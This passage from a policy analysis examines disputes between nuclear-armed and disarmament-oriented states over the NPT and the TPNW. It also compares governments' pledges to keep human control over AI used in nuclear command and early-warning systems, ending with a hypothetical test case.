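| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 50 |

The United States and Russia own 87% of the world's nuclear warheads, and China owns about 5%. But China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026) in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*. American officials emphasize this growth, while Chinese officials emphasize how much smaller their arsenal still is, and the figures support both points. At that rate, China would have 1,550 warheads by the mid-2030s, the number that the United States and Russia could each deploy on long-range forces under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty. It would need about three decades to match the present American stockpile.

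The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. In recent years the decline has come mostly from scrapping warheads that had already left service, so the total has fallen even as the number of usable warheads has grown. New Zealand told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that overall numbers now appear to be rising again (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

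All nine nuclear-armed states are also modernising their arsenals. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) puts world spending on nuclear arsenals at $118.8 billion in 2025, 19% more than the year before. An Italian member of parliament told an ICAN forum that some of the new systems are expected to stay in service until 2085 and others beyond 2100. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 through 2034. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, and France announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners in early 2026.

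New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it let each side inspect the other's bases. It did not cover shorter-range weapons, warheads in storage or Chinese weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

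Disarmament-oriented states see the loss of New START as proof that gradual arms control has stopped working. Nuclear-armed states see it as evidence of how bad security conditions have become, though they blame different governments for those conditions.

### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the NPT states no security conditions for the duty to negotiate. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, during the Vietnam War, and Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia seven weeks later. If hostility between the great powers suspended the duty, the duty would hardly have applied during the treaty's first twenty years.

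The International Court of Justice gave disarmament-oriented states their best legal argument in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the question. The Court found that such use would generally be unlawful, but could not say whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges unanimously found an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament in all its aspects". Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions only pursuing negotiations, so the Court added a duty to reach a result.

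Nuclear-weapon states answer that the advisory opinion is not binding and that the General Assembly had not asked about Article VI. American officials have also argued that the duty can only be to try to conclude a treaty, because success depends on what other states will accept. Nuclear-weapon states can also point to the NPT's preamble, where the parties express a wish to further "the easing of international tension and the strengthening of trust between States" to facilitate disarmament. On this reading, the drafters expected relations to improve before disarmament, or at least alongside it.

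No court has ruled on whether a particular state has broken the obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sought such a ruling in 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three states had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

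In this debate, "conditionality" can refer to either of two claims. The practical claim, which few diplomats would deny, is that governments find it easier to cut their arsenals when they trust each other. The legal claim is that the duty to disarm can wait until trust returns. Nuclear-weapon states usually make the practical claim, but their critics suspect them of acting on the legal one. In 2018 the United States named a diplomatic initiative "Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament", then changed "the Conditions" to "an Environment" a year later, after other states objected to the implication that the duty was conditional.

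Agreed NPT texts do not settle whether disarmament depends on security conditions. The thirteen steps of 2000 call for disarmament in a way that promotes international stability, based on the principle of "undiminished security for all". A nuclear-weapon state can argue that everyone has therefore accepted security as a condition. The New Agenda Coalition reads the same words as a description of how to disarm. According to Sethi and Samudra, it told the Review Conference in May 2026 that the disarmament obligation "should not be conditioned by a security context".

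Security conditions affect how fast states can cut their arsenals, but they are a much weaker excuse for not negotiating, since states that are hostile to each other most need an agreement. That makes the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states in May 2026 hard to defend. Chatham House finds that they forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently.

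### Why disarmament-oriented states refuse to wait

Mexico told the First Committee on 30 October 2025 that total elimination is the only guarantee against the use of nuclear weapons. The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), contains most of the statements in this dispute. Mexico's argument is partly about how risk accumulates over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear use is a constant 1% a year. The chance of at least one use over 80 years is then 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. If better safeguards cut the annual risk tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance over 80 years falls to about 8%. That reduction would be a great achievement, but an 8% chance of nuclear use is still very large, and it keeps growing for as long as the weapons exist.

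This arithmetic leaves out the risks of a world without nuclear weapons. Governments would still know how to build them. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that former nuclear powers would keep plans for rapid rearmament, and that in a crisis each would fear that another would finish a bomb first. Large conventional wars might also become more likely. Elimination would therefore guarantee against nuclear use only if inspectors could catch cheating early and other states could respond without rearming.

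Disarmament-oriented states accept the need for inspection. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on how to verify disarmament. Russia opposed it, arguing that nobody can design inspections before knowing what a treaty would limit, and warned that it would renegotiate any verification scheme from scratch. The United States voted against the group because of its cost, while France supported it. Russia and the United States, which have the most weapons to inspect, rejected a modest attempt to answer one of the main objections to disarmament. Egypt voted in favour but cautioned that studying verification could become an excuse for delay.

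The other main argument is that nuclear weapons cause the insecurity that their owners cite as a reason to keep them. Austria told the committee that the weapons diminish everyone's security and that eliminating them would increase it. South Africa said much the same and added that the present approach gives nuclear-weapon states "a free pass" to continue as they are and even to reinterpret their promises.

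South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up, so it can speak about disarmament from experience. It assembled six, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. But its history also supports the nuclear-armed states' side. The government disarmed as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and both the Cold War and white rule were ending, so the threats that had motivated the programme were already receding.

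Defenders of deterrence reply that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that the great powers have not fought each other directly. They also cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances and which Russia later invaded. However, Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine probably could not have used those weapons soon. Nobody can know whether nuclear weapons caused the long peace between the great powers, because there was no Cold War without them to compare. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 suggest that luck played some part.

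Non-nuclear states also complain that the NPT is applied unfairly. Egypt describes the treaty as a grand bargain in which disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy have equal weight. Inspectors check whether non-nuclear states keep their commitments, but no comparable body checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs. Those five answer that the treaty also protects non-nuclear states from each other, which is true but does not fulfil their own obligation under Article VI to pursue disarmament negotiations.

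### Why nuclear-armed states say that security comes first

Nuclear-armed states make different arguments about disarmament, and several of them blame one another for blocking it. The United States told the First Committee on 3 November 2025 that the problem was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It blamed China for the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War, and Russia for new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone, both of which Russia had tested while the committee was in session. By this account, if the United States cut its arsenal now, it would have fewer weapons while facing two major nuclear rivals, and it would know little about what either was building.

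The concern about two rivals is serious, because a force large enough to deter one may look too small to deter both. But the American record weakens the complaint. In the same statement, the United States said it had voted against the annual resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and was not seeking to ratify the treaty. Chatham House notes that the United States has since threatened to resume nuclear testing.

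China says that disarmament should proceed step by step, maintaining global strategic stability without reducing any state's security. It wants the states with the largest arsenals to make substantial cuts first, to create the conditions for others to join. China also rejects uniform rules on transparency because nuclear forces differ in size, policy and security environment. It has a military reason to do so, since a state with a small arsenal relies partly on attackers not knowing where its weapons are. Disclosures that would do little harm to US forces could expose a much larger share of China's.

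China won't discuss limits on its own arsenal until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. That position was easier to accept when China's arsenal was small and nearly constant. Now that it is growing, the United States hesitates to accept new limits on its own weapons. Each government can sincerely say it is waiting for the other, and neither position provides a way to end the deadlock.

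Russia relies on the idea of strategic stability, which Moscow and Washington agreed in 1990 to define narrowly as a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Russia now uses the term more broadly, to include missile defences, precise conventional weapons, weapons in space and the British and French arsenals. Some of this is reasonable, because conventional strikes and missile defences can threaten a state's ability to retaliate. But under the broader definition, almost any military dispute can become a reason to postpone nuclear cuts.

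France told the committee that it opposes language that ignores the strategic context, which it considers essential to effective and lasting disarmament. It also regards the TPNW as incompatible with the NPT and does not consider it an "effective measure" under Article VI. France has cut its arsenal by about half since the Cold War, which gives its argument some weight. But it is also widening nuclear cooperation in Europe, which is part of the strategic context that other states respond to. Sethi and Samudra criticize all five states on this point, writing that they tie disarmament to "a security environment they themselves create".

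India and Pakistan reject the NPT framework altogether. India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it told the committee that it will not do so. It cites the rule that a state becomes party to a treaty only by free consent. Yet India accepts the World Court's finding that there is a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations, and it supports talks on a convention that would ban nuclear weapons for everyone on equal terms. In the meantime, it relies on what it calls credible minimum deterrence and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan calls the NPT "inherently unequal and discriminatory". It says that it demonstrated its nuclear capability only after India had brought nuclear weapons to South Asia. It also says that humanitarian arguments do not address the security of states that rely on the weapons to deter aggression.

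India and Pakistan risk little by supporting universal disarmament while no negotiations on it are in prospect. Still, their objection reflects a real weakness of the NPT, which does not recognize states that first tested after 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and has no means of limiting their weapons. North Korea goes further than either, telling the committee that its nuclear status is irreversible and written into its constitution, and that American hostility had forced it to acquire the weapons.

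### Japan's resolution and the step-by-step approach

Umbrella states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, try to take a middle position between the two groups. Every year since 1994, Japan has submitted a General Assembly resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons through practical steps. The usual steps are to bring the test-ban treaty into force, ban the production of fissile material for weapons, make arsenals more transparent and negotiate further reductions. The 2025 draft (L.4) added a call for talks on a new arms control framework. The UN General Assembly's *Steps to building a common roadmap towards a world without nuclear weapons* (2025) lists 27 original sponsors, at least 19 of which were American allies under the nuclear umbrella.

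When Japan voted against a separate resolution supporting the TPNW, it said that, as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing in war, it shares the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and it called the TPNW a possible "final passage" to that goal. But only the states that have nuclear weapons can dismantle them, so Japan wants measures that those states might accept. South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, told the committee that disarmament cannot happen overnight and requires effort from nuclear and non-nuclear states alike.

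States in both groups nevertheless objected to L.4. The table lists the positions ten states announced in their explanations of vote, which are formal statements of a state's reasons for its vote.

| State | Vote on L.4 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| China | Against | Politicised text; uniform transparency; a new phrase grouping China with the United States and Russia |
| Iran | Against | Too much stress on non-proliferation at the expense of disarmament |
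| United States | Abstained | Passages on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals; supports the incremental approach |
| France | Abstained | A reference to the TPNW's entry into force |
| India | Abstained | Passages on fissile material, safeguards and the test ban |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Calls for a fissile-material treaty and for universal NPT membership |
| Austria | Abstained | Preconditions for steps agreed in 2010; weak language on modernisation and humanitarian harm |
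| South Africa | Abstained | Conditions on disarmament; unequal treatment of the five nuclear-weapon states |
| Egypt | Abstained | Dilution of existing commitments; weak language on a nuclear-free Middle East |
| Switzerland | In favour | Abstained on one paragraph because it had dropped all references to disarmament |

The dispute over attaching conditions to disarmament centred on paragraph 16 of the preamble, the part of a resolution that gives its reasons. Members of the New Agenda Coalition demanded a separate vote on it. New Zealand said the paragraph adds conditions to a legal obligation, and that progress on disarmament would improve security, "not the other way around". South Africa called it a justification for keeping nuclear deterrence. Ireland's *Explanation of Vote After the Vote* (2025) attributed another abstention to the text's qualifications on disarmament.

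The historical evidence for New Zealand's claim about cause and effect is mixed. The deepest cuts came in the late 1980s and the 1990s, after relations had improved. Yet Washington and Moscow negotiated their first limits on strategic weapons during the Vietnam War. Chatham House also cites the 1985 Review Conference, where the two cooperated to reach consensus although their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Bad relations seem to limit what states can agree on, but they have not always prevented an agreement.

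Austria made the more practical objection that the step-by-step approach "remains stuck at the first step" after nearly two decades. 178 states have ratified the 1996 test-ban treaty, but it cannot enter into force until several others do, including the United States, China, India and Egypt. Negotiations on fissile material have not begun. The sequence gives any state that dislikes a later step a reason to obstruct the current one. Japan could answer that the TPNW, which skipped the sequence, has not removed any warheads either.

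The New Agenda Coalition also wants umbrella states, which are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, to account for their role in deterrence. South Korea and Switzerland objected that a paragraph in the coalition's resolution would create a new category of NPT party, apparently one for umbrella states. These states vote for disarmament while their defence ministries may plan for nuclear use on their behalf, and they would rather not report on both.

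### How the dispute carries over to AI

States that want nuclear weapons eliminated see safeguards on AI as a temporary measure. Mexico presented its 2025 draft resolution on AI in NC3 in the expectation of complete disarmament. The text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asks for human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Zimbabwe said it supported the draft "not as a license for any use or threat of use". The wording in both cases avoids suggesting that human control makes a nuclear arsenal acceptable.

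New Zealand raised a similar worry about L.4, objecting that the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" implies that some nuclear rhetoric is responsible. A rule for the responsible use of AI in NC3 could likewise help a government present its whole arsenal as responsibly managed. This risk is political and hard to measure. But a faulty warning could start a war long before anyone completes disarmament, and most disarmament-oriented governments seem to have decided that a stopgap rule is worth having.

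If deterrence must last, a nuclear-armed state has to convince opponents that a retaliatory order would get through even after an attack. It must therefore replace ageing equipment and keep up with new cyber threats. It must also hide how the system works, because someone who knew which signals a warning classifier ignores could disguise a missile accordingly, and someone with a map of the communication links would know which ones to cut. In October 2025, Russia told the First Committee that talks on AI in NC3 touch extremely sensitive matters and belong primarily among states with nuclear weapons.

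Some technical details need to stay secret, but that does not justify excluding everyone else from the discussion. Fallout and disrupted harvests would also harm countries that took no part in the war. A government can publish who must authorise a launch, or which tasks it will never give to software, without revealing how a sensor works. The United States has released a good deal about its command system, and nobody suggests that this has undone its deterrent.

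A belief in deterrence does not commit a state to using more AI. Its own forces would be the first victims of a false alarm, which is one reason planners have preferred software they can inspect. India wants humans to take nuclear decisions but also thinks AI could improve NC3. Australia, an umbrella state, wants human judgment over nuclear use and favours keeping an open mind about AI that might reduce risks. The dispute over disarmament explains states' views on who should discuss AI in NC3, and for what purpose, better than it explains which tools they will accept.

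### The first TPNW Review Conference

The parties to the TPNW held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty's 75 parties met with 46 observers and 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty. The Associated Press reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Japan did not attend either, and Karim reports that Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of the Hiroshima bombing, criticised its absence.

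The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easier there than at the NPT conference in May because no nuclear-armed government was there to object. The parties also agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for such help in the longer term.

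The declaration differs most from the nuclear-armed states on deterrence. In passages quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), it challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and calls nuclear weapons a fundamental threat to the security of every state. It also says it is imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine immediately.

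Its passage on AI is milder. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, the parties, which have banned nuclear weapons for themselves, warn that using AI and other new technologies for command or early warning could make the weapons more dangerous. They ask nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but do not ask them to keep AI out of the systems that control the weapons.

### Three demands about AI in NC3

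The demands that states make differ in how much of the command system they would constrain.

| Demand | AI that it would still allow | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on launch | Any tool short of the decision, including one that recommends a strike | India and Australia in the First Committee; four of the five nuclear-weapon states in earlier commitments |
| Humans control all of NC3 | Tools for warning, planning and communication that people can supervise and overrule | Mexico and other supporters of its resolution; the TPNW parties |
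| No AI in NC3 | None | No state in the First Committee meetings of 30 October and 3 November 2025, nor the TPNW conference |

The easiest demand to accept is that a human make the launch decision, because it leaves the rest of NC3 unchanged. A president could meet it by approving a strike that software had proposed, based on a warning that software had assessed. Human control of all NC3 would also cover those earlier stages. Officers would need a way to check which signals a warning classifier had discarded, and enough time to disagree with its output. The TPNW declaration explicitly mentions early warning, so it fits this broader demand, but it does not specify what control would involve.

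Removing AI from nuclear command would not ensure that a human decides whether to launch, even though it sounds like the strictest rule. A government could automate retaliation with fixed rules, as the Soviet Union largely did with Perimeter, and still claim that its command system contained no AI. States that want human control therefore have to ask for it directly, whatever they think of machine learning.

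Zimbabwe came closest to demanding that AI be excluded from NC3, but it did not go that far. It told the First Committee that AI should never be in a position to make launch decisions, and that wherever AI is involved in the command system, the weapons must be "totally, impeccably, and impenetrably safeguarded" against error, accident and malice. These words apply to faulty or hostile uses, although a broad reading might leave no room for AI in NC3, since no developer can promise software that never errs. Zimbabwe was also explaining its support for a resolution that accepts AI in NC3 under human control. Mexico does not ask for exclusion either. One of its diplomats, Braulio Fausto, acknowledged at the ICAN forum that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave leaders less time to deliberate.

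Disarmament-oriented states probably have both political and practical reasons for not demanding that AI be excluded from nuclear command systems. A state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons has little reason to specify an acceptable command system, since abolition would eliminate that system too. Demanding exclusion would also lose the support of governments such as Australia's, which see possible benefits in the technology. And a ban would need a definition of AI that separated machine-learning classifiers from the rule-based software that has processed missile warnings for decades. Russia objected to Mexico's much milder text partly because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

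## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons in some form. Their promises cover very different amounts of the command system, mostly because of small differences in wording. People and machines inform a leader's decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and other people and machines carry it out. Some governments promise human control over the decision alone, while others also include informing and executing it, where nearly all the software is.

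### The British, French and American formula

The idea of a public promise came partly from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that the US Congress set up. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission recommended in 2021 that key states declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI affects stability in a crisis.

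Britain promised in its June 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. The promise therefore allows such use. Political control means that elected leaders, in practice the prime minister, decide what happens to the weapons. It does not obviously extend to the software used to warn the prime minister that an attack has begun.

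A broader commitment followed in July 2022 in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for that year's NPT Review Conference. The three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

"Informing" covers the sensors, the assessment of a warning and the briefing, while "executing" covers the coded order, its transmission and the launch. The three governments promised both control and involvement, so an operator who watches a screen but cannot change the result would not be enough. The promise applies only to "critical" actions. A classifier that labels a signal as a missile is plainly critical, while software that schedules radar repairs probably is not, but the paper does not list critical actions, so each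 government can draw the line for itself. The sentence presupposes that a human will take the decision but does not require it.

The paper never mentions AI. This is an advantage, because the promise also covers systems that follow fixed rules, such as Perimeter.

Two other commitments in the same list relate to human control. The three states say they continue to institute procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. They also say they keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. They offered the list as measures the Review Conference could endorse, but the conference ended without a final document. France cited the commitment again in its national report for the 2026 conference.

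### American policy and law

The United States restated the commitment in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the administration's nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Adding "terminate" is useful because a president can halt later strikes even after the first missiles are in flight, and software that advised against stopping could prolong a war.

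The phrase "in the loop" replaced "control and involvement". It is stricter because it means nothing can happen until a person authorises it. An officer cannot authorise every signal that warning software sorts, so the phrase makes sense only if it refers to a later point, such as when an assessment leaves the warning centre.

The Pentagon does not intend to write a new Nuclear Posture Review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The 2022 review is therefore still the latest, although the administration that wrote it has left office. The Trump administration settled some of the doubt about whether the 2022 text still reflects US policy in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, which promised that there would always be "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions".

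The new sentence is close to the old one but leaves out "all actions critical to". This could make the promise stronger, because it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also make the promise weaker, because the 2022 wording required a human for every critical action, while a single officer somewhere in the warning process might count as "a human in the loop for informing". The administration may also have shortened the sentence without intending to change its meaning.

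Congress has also legislated on the subject, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* has two parts, and the first is only a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal effect. In it, Congress welcomes AI as a way to make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, but asks for particular care that the new tools do not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

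The second part states as national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, rather than just not objecting.

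Section 1638 therefore protects human control at the executing stage but not at the informing stage, where Congress would like to see more AI. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, confirms that it allows AI in early warning while final authorisation stays with humans. The American statute is thus narrower than the policy of the last two administrations.

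Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stronger bill. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, describes it as requiring human oversight of all the processes that inform and execute a launch, and as barring federal money for fully autonomous command systems. Compliance with a spending ban is easier to check than compliance with a statement of policy, because auditors can ask what an agency bought. Section 1638 contains no such ban and does not require the Pentagon to report on compliance.

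### China and Russia

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, while discussing the risks of military AI, affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never before joined the United States in such a statement. The statement does not cover the information that reaches a leader before the decision or what happens to an order once it is given.

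The narrow wording may reflect what China was willing to accept. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse an international document containing the broader formula, though it may have had other objections to that text. The United States did not give up the broader formula by agreeing to the narrower one. But the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which quotes existing pledges, attributes the words "informing and executing" only to France and the United Kingdom, and cites the United States for the Lima sentence.

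In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China insists that final responsibility rest with humans and that people control "all relevant weapons systems", as a safeguard against unauthorised actions. This is wider than the Lima sentence in one respect, because it covers the weapons as well as the decision. But the passage does not single out nuclear weapons, and it does not require human control of warning satellites, which are not weapons systems. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than control, since a leader can be responsible for a choice that software largely shaped.

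Russia resisted this language for longer. In December 2024 it told the UN that it regards human control over weapons that use AI as an important constraint and that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and several similar terms into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

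In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, Russia nevertheless used some of the same language. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on the report, quotes Russia on ensuring "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the highest military and political leaders. Russia called this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress and noted that under its doctrine the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Strategic Simplicity knows of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and finds this one encouraging. With this statement, all five nuclear-weapon states had made some commitment to human control.

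Russia's phrase is the hardest of the seven to interpret. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from early warning to maintenance, or it could refer loosely to the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's unofficial translation has "strict oversight" where the commentary has "strict control". Both probably translate the Russian word *kontrol'*, which can mean either. Oversight could mean less than control, because an official who oversees a system may only be checking on it.

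### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, acknowledged on 24 February 2026 that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and stated that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the official text of his address to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva (India, 2026). The Arms Control Association quotes a wider version, in which "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" remain under human control, which could include decisions to move warheads or raise alert levels. The official text should take precedence, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

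Misri also warned against stigmatising new technologies and described an Indian framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, whose principles include reliability, safety and transparency. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, treats the framework as an attempt to put human control into practice. That may be right for conventional forces, but India did not say that the framework applies to nuclear command. India's long-standing call to take nuclear weapons off high alert, which Misri mentioned separately, is probably the better practical safeguard because it would give people time to check software's output.

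In a submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supports this principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Few people would call control meaningful if a leader approved whatever appeared on a screen, but Pakistan did not explain how it would distinguish meaningful control from this kind of formal control. Supporting a principle is also slightly weaker than promising to follow it. However, Pakistan has endorsed the broader formula in another document, so its commitments on paper go further than India's.

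Neither Israel nor North Korea appears to have pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make such a pledge. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command but provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" may mean that officers would carry out standing orders, not that a machine would launch the strike. Even so, no other nuclear-armed state has published anything so close to a promise of automated retaliation.

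### The REAIM summits

The broader formula gained many more supporters through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments produced a "Blueprint for Action". REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) repeats the 2022 working paper's sentence on human control almost word for word and calls such control "especially crucial". It adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which made the sentence easier for disarmament-oriented states to accept.

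South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states supported the summit's blueprint for military AI, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. China was among the states that opted out, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, although it had supported the more modest "Call to Action" in The Hague. Neither document is legally binding.

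The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so a state that endorses only this document makes no commitment on them. The governments did not withdraw the Blueprint's sentence on them, and REAIM presented the new text as building on the Blueprint and as a step towards applying its principles.

Fewer states also endorsed the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 soon after the summit and doubted there would be another summit. The list has since grown to 45 states, including France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan but not the United States.

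Some of the 2026 text would nonetheless be valuable in a nuclear command system. Its supporters agreed that decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as training and fatigue. They also called for records that let investigators trace what a system did, and for limiting systems to the uses for which engineers have tested them. These measures are more practical than anything in the nuclear pledges. The document does not exclude nuclear command from these general rules, but a government could argue that they were not written with NC3 in mind because the document leaves the subject out.

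### Comparing the wording

The table shows each pledge's status and the stages it covers. "Assumed" means the text refers to a leader's decision but does not require a human to make it.

| Pledge | Informing | Deciding | Executing | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | Not mentioned | Yes | Probably | Government policy |
| France, United Kingdom and United States, July 2022 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Joint political commitment |
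| United States, 2022 review | Critical actions | By the president | Critical actions | Executive policy |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Non-binding statement |
| China and United States, November 2024 | No | Yes | No | Leaders' statement |
| United States, section 1638 | No | By the president | Yes | Statute |
| Pakistan's UN submission | No | Yes, "meaningful" | No | Statement |
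| China, 2025 white paper | No | Human responsibility | Weapons under human control | Government policy |
| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | No | Statement |
| Russia, 2026 national report | Unclear | By the president | Unclear | Statement of policy and practice |
| United States, 2026 national report | Yes | By the president | Yes | Executive policy |

Only section 1638 is law, and it is weak. It uses "should not" rather than the stronger "shall not" and sets no penalty, and a court would be unlikely to hear a case about it. A later Congress can repeal it. Executive policy is even easier to change, since a new administration can do so without a vote. But such policy guides the people who write requirements for new equipment, which a sentence in a diplomatic speech may not do.

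None of the pledges is a treaty, but a public promise can still bind a state under international law if the state clearly intends to be bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by announcing that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. France had promised to stop a particular activity, which other states could observe. A promise of human involvement in critical actions is much vaguer, and the governments have mostly presented their pledges as descriptions of existing policy, so it would be difficult to win a claim that the pledges are legally binding.

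### A test case

Suppose that an AI system merges infrared, radar and intelligence data and reports to the American president a 95% chance that a nuclear attack is under way. Of four prepared responses, it ranks a strike on the attacker's remaining silos highest. The president reads the screen, asks one question and picks the top-ranked option. Officers check the president's identity and send the order, and crews launch the missiles.

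This satisfies the pledge Biden and Xi made, and would satisfy India's if an Indian leader were in the same position, because a human made the decision and could have refused. Neither pledge requires anyone to know where the 95% came from. Section 1638 is also satisfied, because people had to act at every step after the president's choice. It would become relevant only if AI weakened the identity check or the weapons themselves.

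It is much less clear that the case satisfies the 2022 formula. On any ordinary reading, merging the data and estimating the chance of an attack are critical to informing the president. So is ranking the options, since the ranking determines which one the president considers first. Human control of these actions depends on whether an officer could see the signals behind the estimate and correct it before it reached the president, which the case does not specify.

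A government might argue that humans were in control because engineers designed the software, operators supervised it and the president was free to reject its advice. This would show that people were involved, but hardly that they had control, because one could say the same of almost any machine that people built and can switch off.

The 95% figure depends partly on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, an estimate that a person or another model had to supply. If a program inferred that estimate from intelligence reports, the most political judgment in the assessment was left to software. Human control over informing a decision would at least require a responsible officer to know the starting estimate and be able to change it.

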